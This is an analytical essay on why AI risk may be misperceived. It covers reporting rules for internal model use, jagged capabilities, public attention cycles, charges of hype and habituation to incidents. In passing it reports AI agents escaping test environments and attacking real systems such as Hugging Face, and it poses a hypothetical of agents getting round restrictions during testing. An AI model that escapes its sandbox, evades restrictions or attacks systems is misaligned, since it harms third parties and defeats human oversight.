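| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large developers must send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
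| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No duty yet | 72 hours, once in effect |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, and a recognised way to comply with the AI Act | Signatories must assess risks during development, but owe a report on a model only when they put it on the EU market | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

California's law does the most about internal use. Companies send the summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. If a company starts using a model internally just after one summary, the model could go unreported until the next, by which time the best models might have gained 3.5 points or more on the index. The summaries are also exempt from public-records requests, so they may narrow the perception gap for that office but not for legislators or the public.

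The federal government relies mainly on companies' cooperation. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, lets agencies test powerful models for up to 30 days before companies share them with trusted partners, if the companies agree. The America First Policy Institute notes that this testing covers only models that a company plans to release. The order also mentions models under development but doesn't make clear whether agencies can test them. The government might never see the models of a company like Safe Superintelligence, which has never released one. The institute proposes requiring companies to disclose any model, at any stage of development, that matches or beats the company's previous best on the government's classified tests.

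Companies' own promises leave them a lot of discretion. Anthropic's policy is to cover an internal model in its regular risk reports when Anthropic decides the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. OpenAI began placing outside assessors in the company in November. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock and Mehta (2026) set out what companies could disclose in public system cards and in private reports to regulators, and weigh the benefits and limits of disclosing each category of information.

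Reporting deadlines would have made only a modest difference in the Medicare case. It is doubtful that the incident was reportable under California's law, whose definition centres on deaths, injuries and models that deceive their developer. If it was reportable and OpenAI learned of the access on 1 August, a 15-day deadline would have brought the report forward by 25 days. If OpenAI learned of it after 26 August, the deadline would have changed nothing. These deadlines all start when a company discovers an incident or concludes that one has occurred, so none would have shortened the six weeks or more in which OpenAI itself didn't know about the access.

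## Uneven abilities and the dismissal of danger

People can misjudge a model even when they use it every day. They may see it summarise a contract well and then miscount the chairs in a photograph. They then have to guess what the mistake implies about tasks they haven't tried.

A system has a jagged capability profile if it is expert at some tasks and fails at others that people find easy. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index report, quoted by VentureBeat, gives the example of AI models that can win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad but can't reliably tell the time. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* that people are uneven too, and they call a model jagged only if its strengths and weaknesses differ from the usual human pattern.

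The term "jagged frontier" comes from a 2023 working paper that Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues later published as *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026). In their experiment, 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group worked without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some guidance on writing prompts. On 18 realistic tasks within GPT-4's abilities, the consultants with AI completed 12.2 percent more tasks, worked 25.1 percent faster and produced better answers. The researchers also chose one task they expected to be beyond GPT-4. On that task, consultants with AI were 19 percent less likely to reach the correct solution than those without it.

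GPT-4 is now an old model, and a single task can't show how often AI misleads its users. But even skilled people doing familiar work had trouble telling where the AI would fail, and they trusted it too much. Someone who sees the failure first may make the opposite mistake and underrate the model's other abilities.

### What people infer from a blunder

A person who can't add two-digit numbers almost certainly can't do calculus. Among people, failure at an easy task is good evidence of failure at related harder ones, so observers may naturally conclude that an AI system that makes a silly mistake can't be dangerous.

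Suppose an official thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a model could carry out a serious cyberattack, and then watches it miscount the objects in a picture. An official who judges the model as they would a person might expect this mistake from 10 percent of dangerous models and 90 percent of harmless ones, so their estimate would fall below 5 percent. But if 90 percent of dangerous models and 99 percent of harmless ones actually make such mistakes, the estimate should fall only to 28 percent.

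Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people judge AI this way. They gave ChatGPT school mathematics problems and found that its success was unrelated to how hard each problem was for people. Participants still expected it to solve about 90 percent of the problems easiest for people and 65 percent of the hardest.

The researchers then showed participants how ChatGPT had done on one problem and asked again about a different one. A failure on an easy problem lowered expectations by an estimated 5 percentage points or so more than a failure on a hard one. A success on a hard problem raised expectations about 13 points more than a success on an easy one, so impressive results may mislead people even more than blunders do.

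In a second experiment, 905 current or expectant parents saw real mistakes by a parenting chatbot. Some saw mistakes that a reasonable person might make, and others saw stranger ones that parents had rated as equally useless. Afterwards, 49 percent of the first group chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39 percent of the second.

Results from other experiments are more mixed. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool that sometimes failed to draw a diagram correctly. Participants could then bid for the chance to use the tool and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. They bid an average of 23 cents after seeing it fail on easy diagrams and 25 cents after seeing it fail on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The errors followed a simple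 pattern, and the researchers suggest that people may accept uneven abilities if they can predict where the tool will fail.

People also don't assume that an AI that fails at one task will fail at every other. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of how seeing an AI's answer to one question affected people's expectations about another. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, expectations didn't change. An official who sees an AI miscount the objects in a photograph might therefore keep the same view of AI hacking, unless the official sees both as signs of general intelligence. Vafa and colleagues also found that people could become overconfident about the largest models after seeing only a few answers.

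These experiments measured people's beliefs about AI's ability and their willingness to use it, but not how dangerous they thought it was. A blunder could make someone more worried, because an unreliable system that controls a power station is dangerous too. The experiments make it plausible that visible failures lead people to dismiss real dangers, but they don't show how often this happens among the people who decide AI policy.

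### The manager and the laboratory employee

In *We're living in an AI twilight zone*, a September Axios column, VandeHei and Allen (2026) describe AI as underwhelming in daily use and terrifying in its trajectory. They contrast a typical mid-career manager with an Anthropic employee. The manager has little time to experiment, uses AI mostly for searches, emails and presentations, and doesn't understand the hype. The Anthropic employee watches new models improve all day and is often mesmerised or frightened by what they do.

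Part of this difference comes from the disclosure lag, but the manager and the employee could disagree even if they had access to the same model. Someone who uses a model to write an email learns very little about whether it can find a flaw in banking software. They could also both be right, because the manager is judging how useful AI is now and the employee is judging how fast it is improving.

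The column is an opinion piece and gives no survey figures for its claim that most people find AI only modestly useful. The employee may also overestimate the danger, since such people, according to VandeHei and Allen, spend their evenings and weekends discussing AI with others who are equally obsessed.

### A project with one weak step

Consider a harmful project with five steps, all of which must succeed. An AI system has a 95 percent chance of completing each of the first four and a 10 percent chance of completing the fifth. If the steps are independent, the chance that the whole project succeeds is

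0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.08

or about 8 percent. The table shows how the result changes when different steps improve.

| Case | First four steps, each | Fifth step | Average score | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 95% | 10% | 78% | 8% |
| The first four become perfect | 100% | 10% | 82% | 10% |
| Only the fifth improves | 95% | 90% | 94% | 73% |

An observer who initially saw the system fail at the fifth step could reasonably conclude that it would probably fail at the project. Once that step improves, this conclusion is wrong, because the project has become nine times as likely to succeed, although the average score has risen by only about a fifth. An observer who still relies on the old failure would miss this change entirely, and even tracking the average would reveal little of it.

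Even the original dismissal assumes that the system gets one attempt and no help. If it could try the fifth step ten times and recognise a success, it would have a 65 percent chance of completing that step and a 53 percent chance of completing the project. If a person did the fifth step instead and succeeded 90 percent of the time, the project's chance of success would be 73 percent, with no improvement in the AI.

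How much a visible failure matters also depends on whether the project requires the missing ability. If none of the five steps involves counting objects in pictures, a system's failure to count them is weak evidence about whether the project will succeed.

### Whether the weak abilities are catching up

Much of the evidence points to broad improvement in AI. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to evaluate AI on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from American jobs. The researchers found little sign of sudden jumps confined to a few kinds of task. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60 percent in mid-2024 to over 70 percent by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, the researchers expect that by 2030 the best models will complete most text-based tasks to a minimally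 sufficient standard, with success rates of 88 to 97 percent.

Steady gains on single tasks can still sharply raise the chance of completing a long project. If a project has five independent steps, a 60 percent success rate on each gives an 8 percent chance of completing it, and 70 percent gives 17 percent. At 88 percent the chance is 53 percent, and at 97 percent it is 86 percent. The tasks in the study were ordinary office work, so these figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not a forecast of any particular attack.

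Morris and colleagues propose a way to measure unevenness directly. For each task, they express a model's score as the number of standard deviations above or below the human average:

z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

They limit z to a range such as −3 to 3. Their jaggedness index is the standard deviation of z across all tasks, so a model that is equally far above the human average on every task scores zero.

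In a worked example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 in mathematics and −1.02 in visual reasoning, which gives an index of 1.50. The newer Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.29 and 0.47, for an index of 0.91. Its profile was smoother because visual reasoning, its weaker ability, had improved more than mathematics. Two tasks can only illustrate the method, and Morris and colleagues leave a proper estimate of the index to future research.

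A larger set of tests gave a less even result. In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) gave six Google models, from Gemini 1.5 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro, tests based on ideas from human intelligence tests. The odds of a correct answer were over 50 times as high for the newest model as for the oldest. The models came close to mastering algebra puzzles written in words but improved more slowly on the same kind of puzzle in picture form. Their ability to spot a missing part of an image largely stagnated. OpenAI's models, up to GPT-5.4, showed a similarly uneven pattern on the visual tests.

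A model's abilities can be uneven even when models rank similarly on different benchmarks. If every model were much worse with pictures than with text, the best at text could still be the best at pictures. Uneven abilities are therefore compatible with Epoch AI's finding of a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, where 1 would mean that both benchmarks put the models in exactly the same order.

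The correlation may also be weakening. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that a single general factor could explain 92 percent of the variation in scores on four benchmarks among models released between March 2023 and March 2024. It could explain 64 percent among those released from September 2024, when companies began to train models specifically for reasoning. The later group contained only four models, so the fall may not be real.

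Forecasters therefore have no good reason to assume that a particular weakness will last, or that all weaknesses will disappear at the same rate. The safest course is to track the abilities that a given danger requires, including the weakest.

### What persistent failures show

Critics such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Yann LeCun think current systems lack basic abilities that more of the same training won't supply. Their evidence is that these systems still fail at simple tasks after several generations of training. If causing a catastrophe over months in the real world requires one of the missing abilities, high scores in mathematics or coding are not enough to make a system dangerous.

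Some evidence supports this view. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues suspect that the design of current models limits their visual abilities, although they accept that the cause might be a shortage of suitable training images. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* introduced a test based on a complex board game, and the results suggested that AI struggles to learn from experience. A system that can't learn from its mistakes would have trouble with any long plan that meets unexpected resistance. The trial with novices in a biology laboratory also showed that benchmark scores can exaggerate how much AI helps people in practice.

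The other side argues that danger depends on a system's strongest relevant abilities. Morris and colleagues give the example of a system that unexpectedly becomes much better at finding software flaws, which could put power grids or banks at risk before their defences improved. Such a system could do great harm even if it couldn't read a clock. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the same month that Epoch AI published its board-game results. The attack showed that uneven systems can already cause real damage, though it was not a catastrophe.

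Morris and colleagues see merit in both arguments. They note that a very uneven system may depend on people to make up for its weaknesses, which arguably makes it less likely to escape human control. They add that complex catastrophic acts rarely rely on one narrow skill. A higher minimum level of ability across many tasks could therefore be a warning sign, even if no single score looks alarming.

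Much of the disagreement depends on who or what can supply the ability an AI system lacks. A terrorist group can use AI for the steps AI does well and have people do the rest. An AI system that tried to seize power against human opposition would have far less help, so a real inability to learn or plan could stop it. Someone could therefore consistently treat AI failures as weak evidence against the danger of AI-assisted attacks and much stronger evidence against the danger of loss of control.

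### Evidence that would separate the two views

Both sides can explain almost any single failure after the fact, so they would need to name the ability and the danger in advance. Some tests would then give different results depending on who is right.

| Test | Result that would support the critics | Result that would support the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Measure one named weakness in several generations of models | It stays flat while other abilities improve | It catches up without a new type of system |
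| Simulate whole harmful projects with no human help | Systems keep failing where they need the missing ability | Systems complete the projects or find a way round the weak step |
| Repeat the projects with a person helping | Even skilled help makes little difference | Modest help is enough |

Results on the first test are mixed. The ability to spot missing parts of a picture improved little across six Gemini models. But on the unfamiliar puzzles of ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored more than twice as high as the earlier Claude Opus 5, even in the less favourable of Astra's two set-ups. Neither result shows whether the ability tested is necessary for a catastrophe. Simulations of whole projects would provide more direct evidence, as long as the testers brought out the system's full ability.

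The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a briefing for policymakers, recommends asking people what evidence would change their minds about a risk, and whether they expect to see it while there is still time to act. For someone who counts on AI failing at one step of a dangerous project, that evidence would be a success at that step. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) recommends testing each new model on tasks that earlier ones failed. If officials in the five-step example tested the fifth step only once a year, they could keep believing the chance of success was 8 percent for almost 12 months after it had risen to 73 percent.

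## Hype, perceived plateaus and swings in attention

Legislators who think AI is dangerous may still do nothing because other problems come first. Suppose a committee has time for five bills and its members rank AI tenth among the country's problems. Even if their estimate of the danger doubles, they won't take up an AI bill unless AI also moves into the top five. A forecaster therefore needs to know how much attention decision-makers give AI, as well as how much risk they perceive.

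Gallup's polls from 2020 show that belief and attention can diverge. The share of Americans who rated the economy as poor rose from 8 percent in January to 33 percent in July, according to figures republished by Gallup (2026). But in Gallup's long-running *Most Important Problem* poll, the share who named an economic problem as the country's most important went from 10 percent to 9. People had noticed that the economy was in trouble, but their attention had turned to the pandemic.

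Something similar holds for AI. Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026), a survey that ended on 4 October, found that half of American adults were very concerned about AI's role in the economy. Yet AI ranked only 11th of 16 election issues in Pew's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), with 44 percent of registered voters calling it very important to their vote.

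Even 44 percent may exaggerate how much attention AI gets, since each voter could call any number of issues very important. Gallup asks an open question about the most important problem, so people have to choose among issues. From March to September 2026, no more than 1 percent of Americans named the advance of computers or technology. Gallup may have counted some worries about AI taking jobs as answers about unemployment, but few people named unemployment either.

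Congressional staff had noticed that voters ranked AI low. In *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), Punchbowl News' April survey of senior staff, 6 percent expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top three issues in the November elections. Regulation is still possible when public attention is low. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) notes that elites and institutions mostly determine policy on issues the public ranks low. Policy then depends more on lobbying and on what a few officials believe.

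### The issue-attention cycle

The economist Anthony Downs proposed a theory of how public attention rises and falls. Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, argued that Americans rarely focus on one domestic problem for long, even when it is important and remains unsolved. He described five stages:

1. Pre-problem: some experts are alarmed, but the public pays little attention. The problem itself is usually worse now than it will be when the public discovers it.
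2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm: dramatic events frighten people, who also become confident that society can solve the problem fairly quickly.
3. Realising the cost: people learn that a solution would take a lot of money and large sacrifices, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements causing the problem.
4. Gradual decline: some people get discouraged, some avoid the subject because it frightens them, and others get bored. By then a newer issue is usually entering the second stage.
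5. Post-problem: the issue gets little attention apart from occasional revivals. But agencies and programmes created during the alarm usually survive, and average attention stays higher than it was before the discovery.

Downs, writing about the environment, observed that public attitudes had changed much faster than the environment itself. *Issue-attention cycle* (2018), a blog post that reprints part of his article, adds that economic conditions are a perennial concern in Gallup's polls, while most other issues come and go. But concern about the economy also varies a great deal. In February 2009, 86 percent of Americans named an economic problem, more than nine times the share in July 2020.

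### Ability and attention since 2023

AI ability has grown fairly steadily. On Epoch's Capabilities Index, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. That is a rise of about 16 points a year, close to the best score's rise of 14 to 15 points a year since 2024.

News coverage of AI has fluctuated much more. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) measured the share of news articles that discussed AI over 30 years. The share began to fall in 1987, at the start of an "AI winter" in which enthusiasm for the field collapsed. It reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose sharply from late 2009. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) reports that several later studies found another sharp increase. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) cites a finding that 47 percent of articles centred on AI explicitly address risks.

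By 2025, more coverage had not made people much more curious about AI catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues found that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite prominent open letters and an international summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

Warnings from people leaving AI companies show how erratic attention can be. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares how many views three of them received on social media. The last column of the table estimates how much AI ability had grown since the previous warning, based on growth of 14 to 15 index points a year.

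| Author | Company and date | Views | Growth in ability since the previous warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | 6.1 million | – |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours | About 25 points |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | Over 100 million within days | 8 to 9 points |

Views fell by more than 80% while AI ability grew a great deal, then rose a hundredfold in seven months when ability grew at an ordinary rate. The counts cover different lengths of time, and one person can view a post repeatedly, but neither problem could explain a difference this large.

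### The plateau talk of August 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 after heavy promotion. Sam Altman compared using it to talking to an expert with a PhD in any subject. Within days, users were sharing its mistakes and asking OpenAI to bring back an older model, GPT-4o. Gary Marcus called GPT-5 overhyped and underwhelming, and the computer scientist Cal Newport asked in *The New Yorker* whether AI might not get much better than this.

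The ability data did not show a plateau. The best score on Epoch's index kept rising at about its previous rate, and METR's larger task set later gave GPT-5 a longer time horizon than the original set had.

The sceptics had a point about expectations, since measured progress in 2025 was slower than in *AI 2027*. Anyone who had expected progress to accelerate as it does in that scenario was right to be disappointed. A steady rise on a benchmark index also doesn't prove that a model has become more useful to the people complaining about it.

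AI's history also made a plateau easier to believe in. Chauvet (2018), in *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate*, claimed that since 1958 early successes in AI had given way to criticism and unexpected difficulties, or even stagnation, in 30-year cycles. But that period was long enough for only two such cycles, too few to establish a pattern.

### Why steady growth can look like a stall

Frequent releases make each improvement smaller. If the best score rises by 15 points a year, it rises by about 5 points in four months, the time between OpenAI's releases of o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5. It rises by about 3 points in 73 days, the time between the releases of Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. If users notice only differences of more than 5 points, they could try every new model for a year and never notice an improvement, even though the best score rose by 15. Someone who tried AI once a year would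 notice the 15-point difference.

Tests also become less informative as scores approach 100 percent. A common way to model a test is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

where p is the share of questions a model answers correctly and x is its ability minus the difficulty of the test. Suppose ability grows by one unit a year and x starts at 0. The score goes from 50 percent to 73, 88, 95 and 98, so the yearly gain shrinks from 23 points to 3 without any slowdown. Broken questions make this worse, because they can stop the score from rising well before it reaches 100.

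Publicity affects what people compare a new model with. If a company's publicity leads people to expect a 20-point improvement and the model delivers 5, they may conclude that progress has stalled. The same model might have impressed them if the company had released it quietly. Perceived ability rises too high before the launch and may fall too low after it, even though actual ability grew at a constant rate.

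Attention to AI's harms doesn't have to fall when its perceived ability does. Searches for "AI regulation" began to rise in the same month as the talk of a plateau, because parents and others were reading about the suicides. A model with one number for public interest in AI couldn't represent this, since people can think progress is over and still want stricter rules for existing systems.

### The alarm of September 2026

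In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him. He put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent and wrote that Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems.

Politicians reacted within about 48 hours. Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders was working on legislation to pause AI development. By 14 September Anthropic's chief executive had suggested the industry slow down, as Veiga reported in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*.

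Coxon's argument was not obviously new. Lichtenberg counts at least four earlier departures or group statements since 2023, some by more senior people. One of Lichtenberg's two explanations for the much larger response to Coxon is that the public had already turned against AI for other reasons, so a warning about AI companies reached people who already distrusted them. Several trackers found that majorities began to oppose data centres in February and March 2026, and by September, polls showed that at least 71 percent of people opposed a local one.

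The other explanation is an availability cascade, a term from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it, and others hear it more often. Chance can matter a lot at the start, for example if a popular account shares one post and ignores a similar one. True and false claims can both spread this way, so 100 million views are not evidence that Coxon was right.

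Neither explanation gives enough weight to what happened over the summer, when AI agents broke out of their test environments and attacked real systems. People who read Coxon's warning had better evidence for it than people who read Sharma's in February. Measured ability did not jump in September, since Astra's score was close to the existing trend. But if people had been paying too little attention, a sudden rise in attention would bring it closer to the right level, even if the danger had not suddenly changed.

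The post reached an enormous audience, but the alarm did not make AI a leading election issue. Pew Research Center ranked AI 11th several weeks later. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities in late October.

A political party that expects to win votes on AI could keep it on the agenda after news coverage declines. According to *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, an issue needs heavy media coverage, relevance to the public and competing political positions to become politicised. AI had the coverage, but in July Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51 percent of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. By October, 54 percent of Democratic voters and 34 percent of Republican voters called the issue very important.

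### Whether AI fits the cycle

AI fits Downs's first stage well, because experts warned about it for years before most politicians took an interest. September 2026 resembles the second stage, although Hubinger's admission that there is no plan doesn't fit the euphoria Downs described. The third may follow if voters learn what they would have to give up for a long pause. Polls from October are too early to show a decline in public interest.

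Downs thought that problems that go through the cycle generally share three characteristics to some degree. One is that most people don't suffer from the problem directly; usually fewer than 15 percent do, by his estimate. This describes AI so far, but it may not for long. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27 percent of workers worry about technology making their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. If many of them did lose their jobs, AI would be much harder to ignore.

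Another characteristic Downs described is that the problem comes from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority. AI clearly fits, since many people use it and investors have put a lot of money into it. It fits the last characteristic badly, because Downs expected attention to fade from problems that aren't exciting or have stopped being so, and new models and incidents keep making AI newsworthy. Attention to AI may therefore return every few months instead of fading for good.

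The essay *Frontier Panic* (2026), in the magazine Palladium, describes alarm about climate change giving way to alarm about AI, much as Downs expected one issue to replace another. Gallup's figures don't show this shift among the public. In September 2026, 1 percent of Americans named the environment as the most important problem and 1 percent named technology.

A lapse in attention would probably do more harm with AI than with the problems Downs studied, which he thought were usually at their worst before the public discovered them. AI ability keeps growing, so legislators who lose interest for a year would come back to systems that score about 15 points higher on the index. But any agency they had already set up would probably have kept working, so a forecaster who assumes that all caution disappears when news coverage fades is likely to underestimate how much remains.

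### Warnings as marketing

Some critics think AI companies exaggerate the danger to advertise their products. An opinion article in the Indian business newspaper Mint argues that the companies want investors to buy shares in their coming trillion-dollar stock market listings, but have too few examples of businesses earning immediate returns from AI. Frightening stories get more attention than cheerful ones and suggest that the products are very powerful. Warning about their own products also makes companies look responsible, so governments may trust them to fix the problem.

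The suspicion predates the listings. New Lines Magazine's *AI hype and panic are two sides of the same coin* points out that Elon Musk and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange turned out to be a fraud, were among the biggest promoters of fears about an AI apocalypse. It suggests that a cynic might see promoting these fears as a way to stay in the news and look important.

The charge is convincing against executives who are about to sell shares, but it explains other evidence poorly. The Mint article treats the attack on Hugging Face as a story that helps the industry, yet Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. The article also claims the people spreading these warnings avoid blaming particular companies, but Coxon named two.

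Many of the warnings also cost someone money. An employee who resigns gives up a salary, and a company that withholds a product gives up sales. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public, and OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra. People who resign may gain fame or a new career, but withholding a product is still weaker evidence of sincerity, because a company can gain prestige from having something too dangerous to sell and may release a similar product soon afterwards.

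Frightening the public is also a risky way to sell AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that AI companies worry about public dislike of AI and data centres. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data centre projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026. The opponents may have been more concerned about electricity bills than extinction, but companies that need data centres have little reason to make themselves more unpopular.

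A forecaster can treat the charge of hype as a discount on insiders' claims. Suppose an official puts the chance of serious danger at 20 percent. A sincere insider would warn 60 percent of the time if the danger was serious and 20 percent if it wasn't. After hearing a warning, the official should raise the estimate to 43 percent. If half of all insiders would warn regardless of what they believed, the estimate should rise only to 25 percent.

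So even after a heavy discount, the official's estimate stays at or above the original 20 percent. To justify a lower figure, a critic would have to show that insiders warn more often when the danger is small, perhaps because companies with weak products most need the publicity. The discount should also depend on the source. A warning from a chief executive preparing a share sale deserves a larger discount than one from a former employee, and a victim's report of an attack needs hardly any.

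### Whether warnings of extinction crowd out other concerns

Another common complaint is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, others about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, and others about possible benefits. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes the results, published in 2025.

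The headlines about catastrophe made participants more afraid of it, but they still worried more about present problems such as biased decisions and job losses. The researchers concluded that people can take both kinds of risk seriously, and that warnings about one don't automatically reduce concern about the other.

This is good evidence about what individuals believe after reading a few headlines. It is weaker evidence about legislatures, because a person can easily worry about two problems at once, but a committee that spends its week on superintelligence has less time for biased hiring software. One issue could still crowd out the other there even if every member was equally worried about both.

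Everyday concerns may take attention from catastrophe more often than the reverse. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages about AI on 1,063 people, and those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The researchers argue for campaigns about everyday harm, which they expect to create demand for rules that also reduce larger risks.

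Public pressure can grow strong without producing the kind of caution that a forecast of catastrophe assumes, because the effect depends on which rules people demand. In October, 61 percent of voters disliked leaders who support building data centres near them, and only 8 percent liked such leaders. A limit on data centres could slow AI development by restricting computing power, or it could move the buildings to another state. Either way, it would not require anyone to test an unreleased model for dangerous abilities.

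## Habituation to repeated incidents

Attention to AI jumps after an alarming incident, but such incidents have become frequent. If each one ends without a catastrophe, people may respond less to the next, even as the systems involved become more capable. The incidents might then widen the gap between perceived and actual risk when they could have narrowed it.

Strictly speaking, habituation is a weakening response to a repeated signal. Someone who moves next to a railway soon stops noticing the trains, but doesn't conclude that they have become quieter. Similarly, an official could stop reading about AI incidents while still believing they are serious. Four other effects also reduce caution, but each changes something different in the observer.

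| Effect | What repeats | What changes in the observer |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | The same kind of signal | The strength of the reaction, even if beliefs stay the same |
| False-alarm fatigue | Warnings that nothing follows | Trust in whoever gives the warning |
| Normalisation of deviance | Breaches of a safety rule without disaster | The standard of acceptable behaviour |
| Reading near misses as proof of safety | Narrow escapes | The sense of how dangerous the situation is |
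| Shifting baselines | Small increases in risk | The level used for judging a new risk |

Accurate figures might help an official who underestimates the danger because they treat narrow escapes as proof of safety. An official who has grown used to incidents may already accept those figures, so repeating them would achieve little. In a model, habituation weakens the response function and can leave perceived risk unchanged.

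### False alarms

Some loss of trust after a false alarm is reasonable. Suppose a good watchdog's warnings come true half the time and a bad one's come true a tenth of the time, and an official thinks a watchdog is equally likely to be good or bad. After three false alarms, the official should put the chance that the watchdog is good at about 15 percent and the chance that its next warning is right at about 16 percent, down from 30 percent.

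People don't always lose trust this way. In 1996 many people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. Hurricane Fran threatened later that year. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter that looked for a "cry wolf" effect and found none. The unnecessary evacuations for Bertha played only a minor role in people's decisions about Fran.

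A more harmful false alarm might do more to weaken people's response to later warnings. A commenter on security expert Bruce Schneier's post *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) recalled the mass evacuation of Houston before Hurricane Rita, during which some people died, and doubted that residents would respond the same way to the next hurricane. An AI pause that cost billions and later looked unnecessary might be more like Rita than Bertha.

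Warnings of AI catastrophe are also hard to prove false. One year without a disaster doesn't refute a forecast that put the chance of one at 10 percent over ten years. Listeners may still treat the forecast as wrong and trust the next warning less than they should.

### Broken rules that become normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalisation of deviance" in her study of the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Literary Hub's *How We Prepare for the Worst Case Scenario or Fail To* explains that people depart from a safety standard, no catastrophe follows, and with repetition the departure becomes the organisation's normal practice. Before Challenger was lost, the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets had shown damage on flights that returned safely.

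The same thing could happen at an AI company without anyone becoming careless. Suppose staff must investigate whenever an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, gets round a restriction during testing. The first investigation takes a week and finds no harm. By the twentieth case, staff finish in an hour. The company now accepts behaviour that once stopped its work, although nobody has concluded that the agents are safer.

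Madsen and his co-authors studied NASA's safety climate. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports that recognition of near misses rose when leaders emphasised the significance of a project, and when they emphasised safety over goals such as efficiency. A company may therefore report more incidents after it has become more careful, which makes incident counts harder for outsiders to interpret.

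### Shifting baselines

AI companies often judge a new model by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to some baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, calls this approach sensible in general. Marginal risk is usually easier to measure than total risk, but it depends on the baseline. GovAI lists several possible baselines, including human performance, the technology of an earlier year and the company's own previous model.

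*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns about baselines that include the riskiest models already available. Each new model may then look only slightly more dangerous than the last, while the total danger becomes unacceptable. Suppose a company releases any model that raises the risk of some disaster by no more than 10 percent over the riskiest model on the market. Eight models in a row could meet that limit and together raise the risk by 114 percent.

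In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) credit Alaga and Chen with calling this a "boiling frog" dynamic, after the story of a frog that stays in slowly heating water. Competition can speed up the process. Some companies' safety policies let them weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. If several companies have such a policy, one careless release could lower the standard for all of them.

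It can be reasonable to compare a model with what is already available. If a rival's chatbot already explains how to make a poison, withholding a second chatbot that does the same protects few people. But a government that wants to know how dangerous the situation has become needs to know the total risk. An official who sees only the yearly increases could judge every release correctly and still not know that the total has doubled. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines* recommends that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to bring total risk down by the time it becomes unacceptable.

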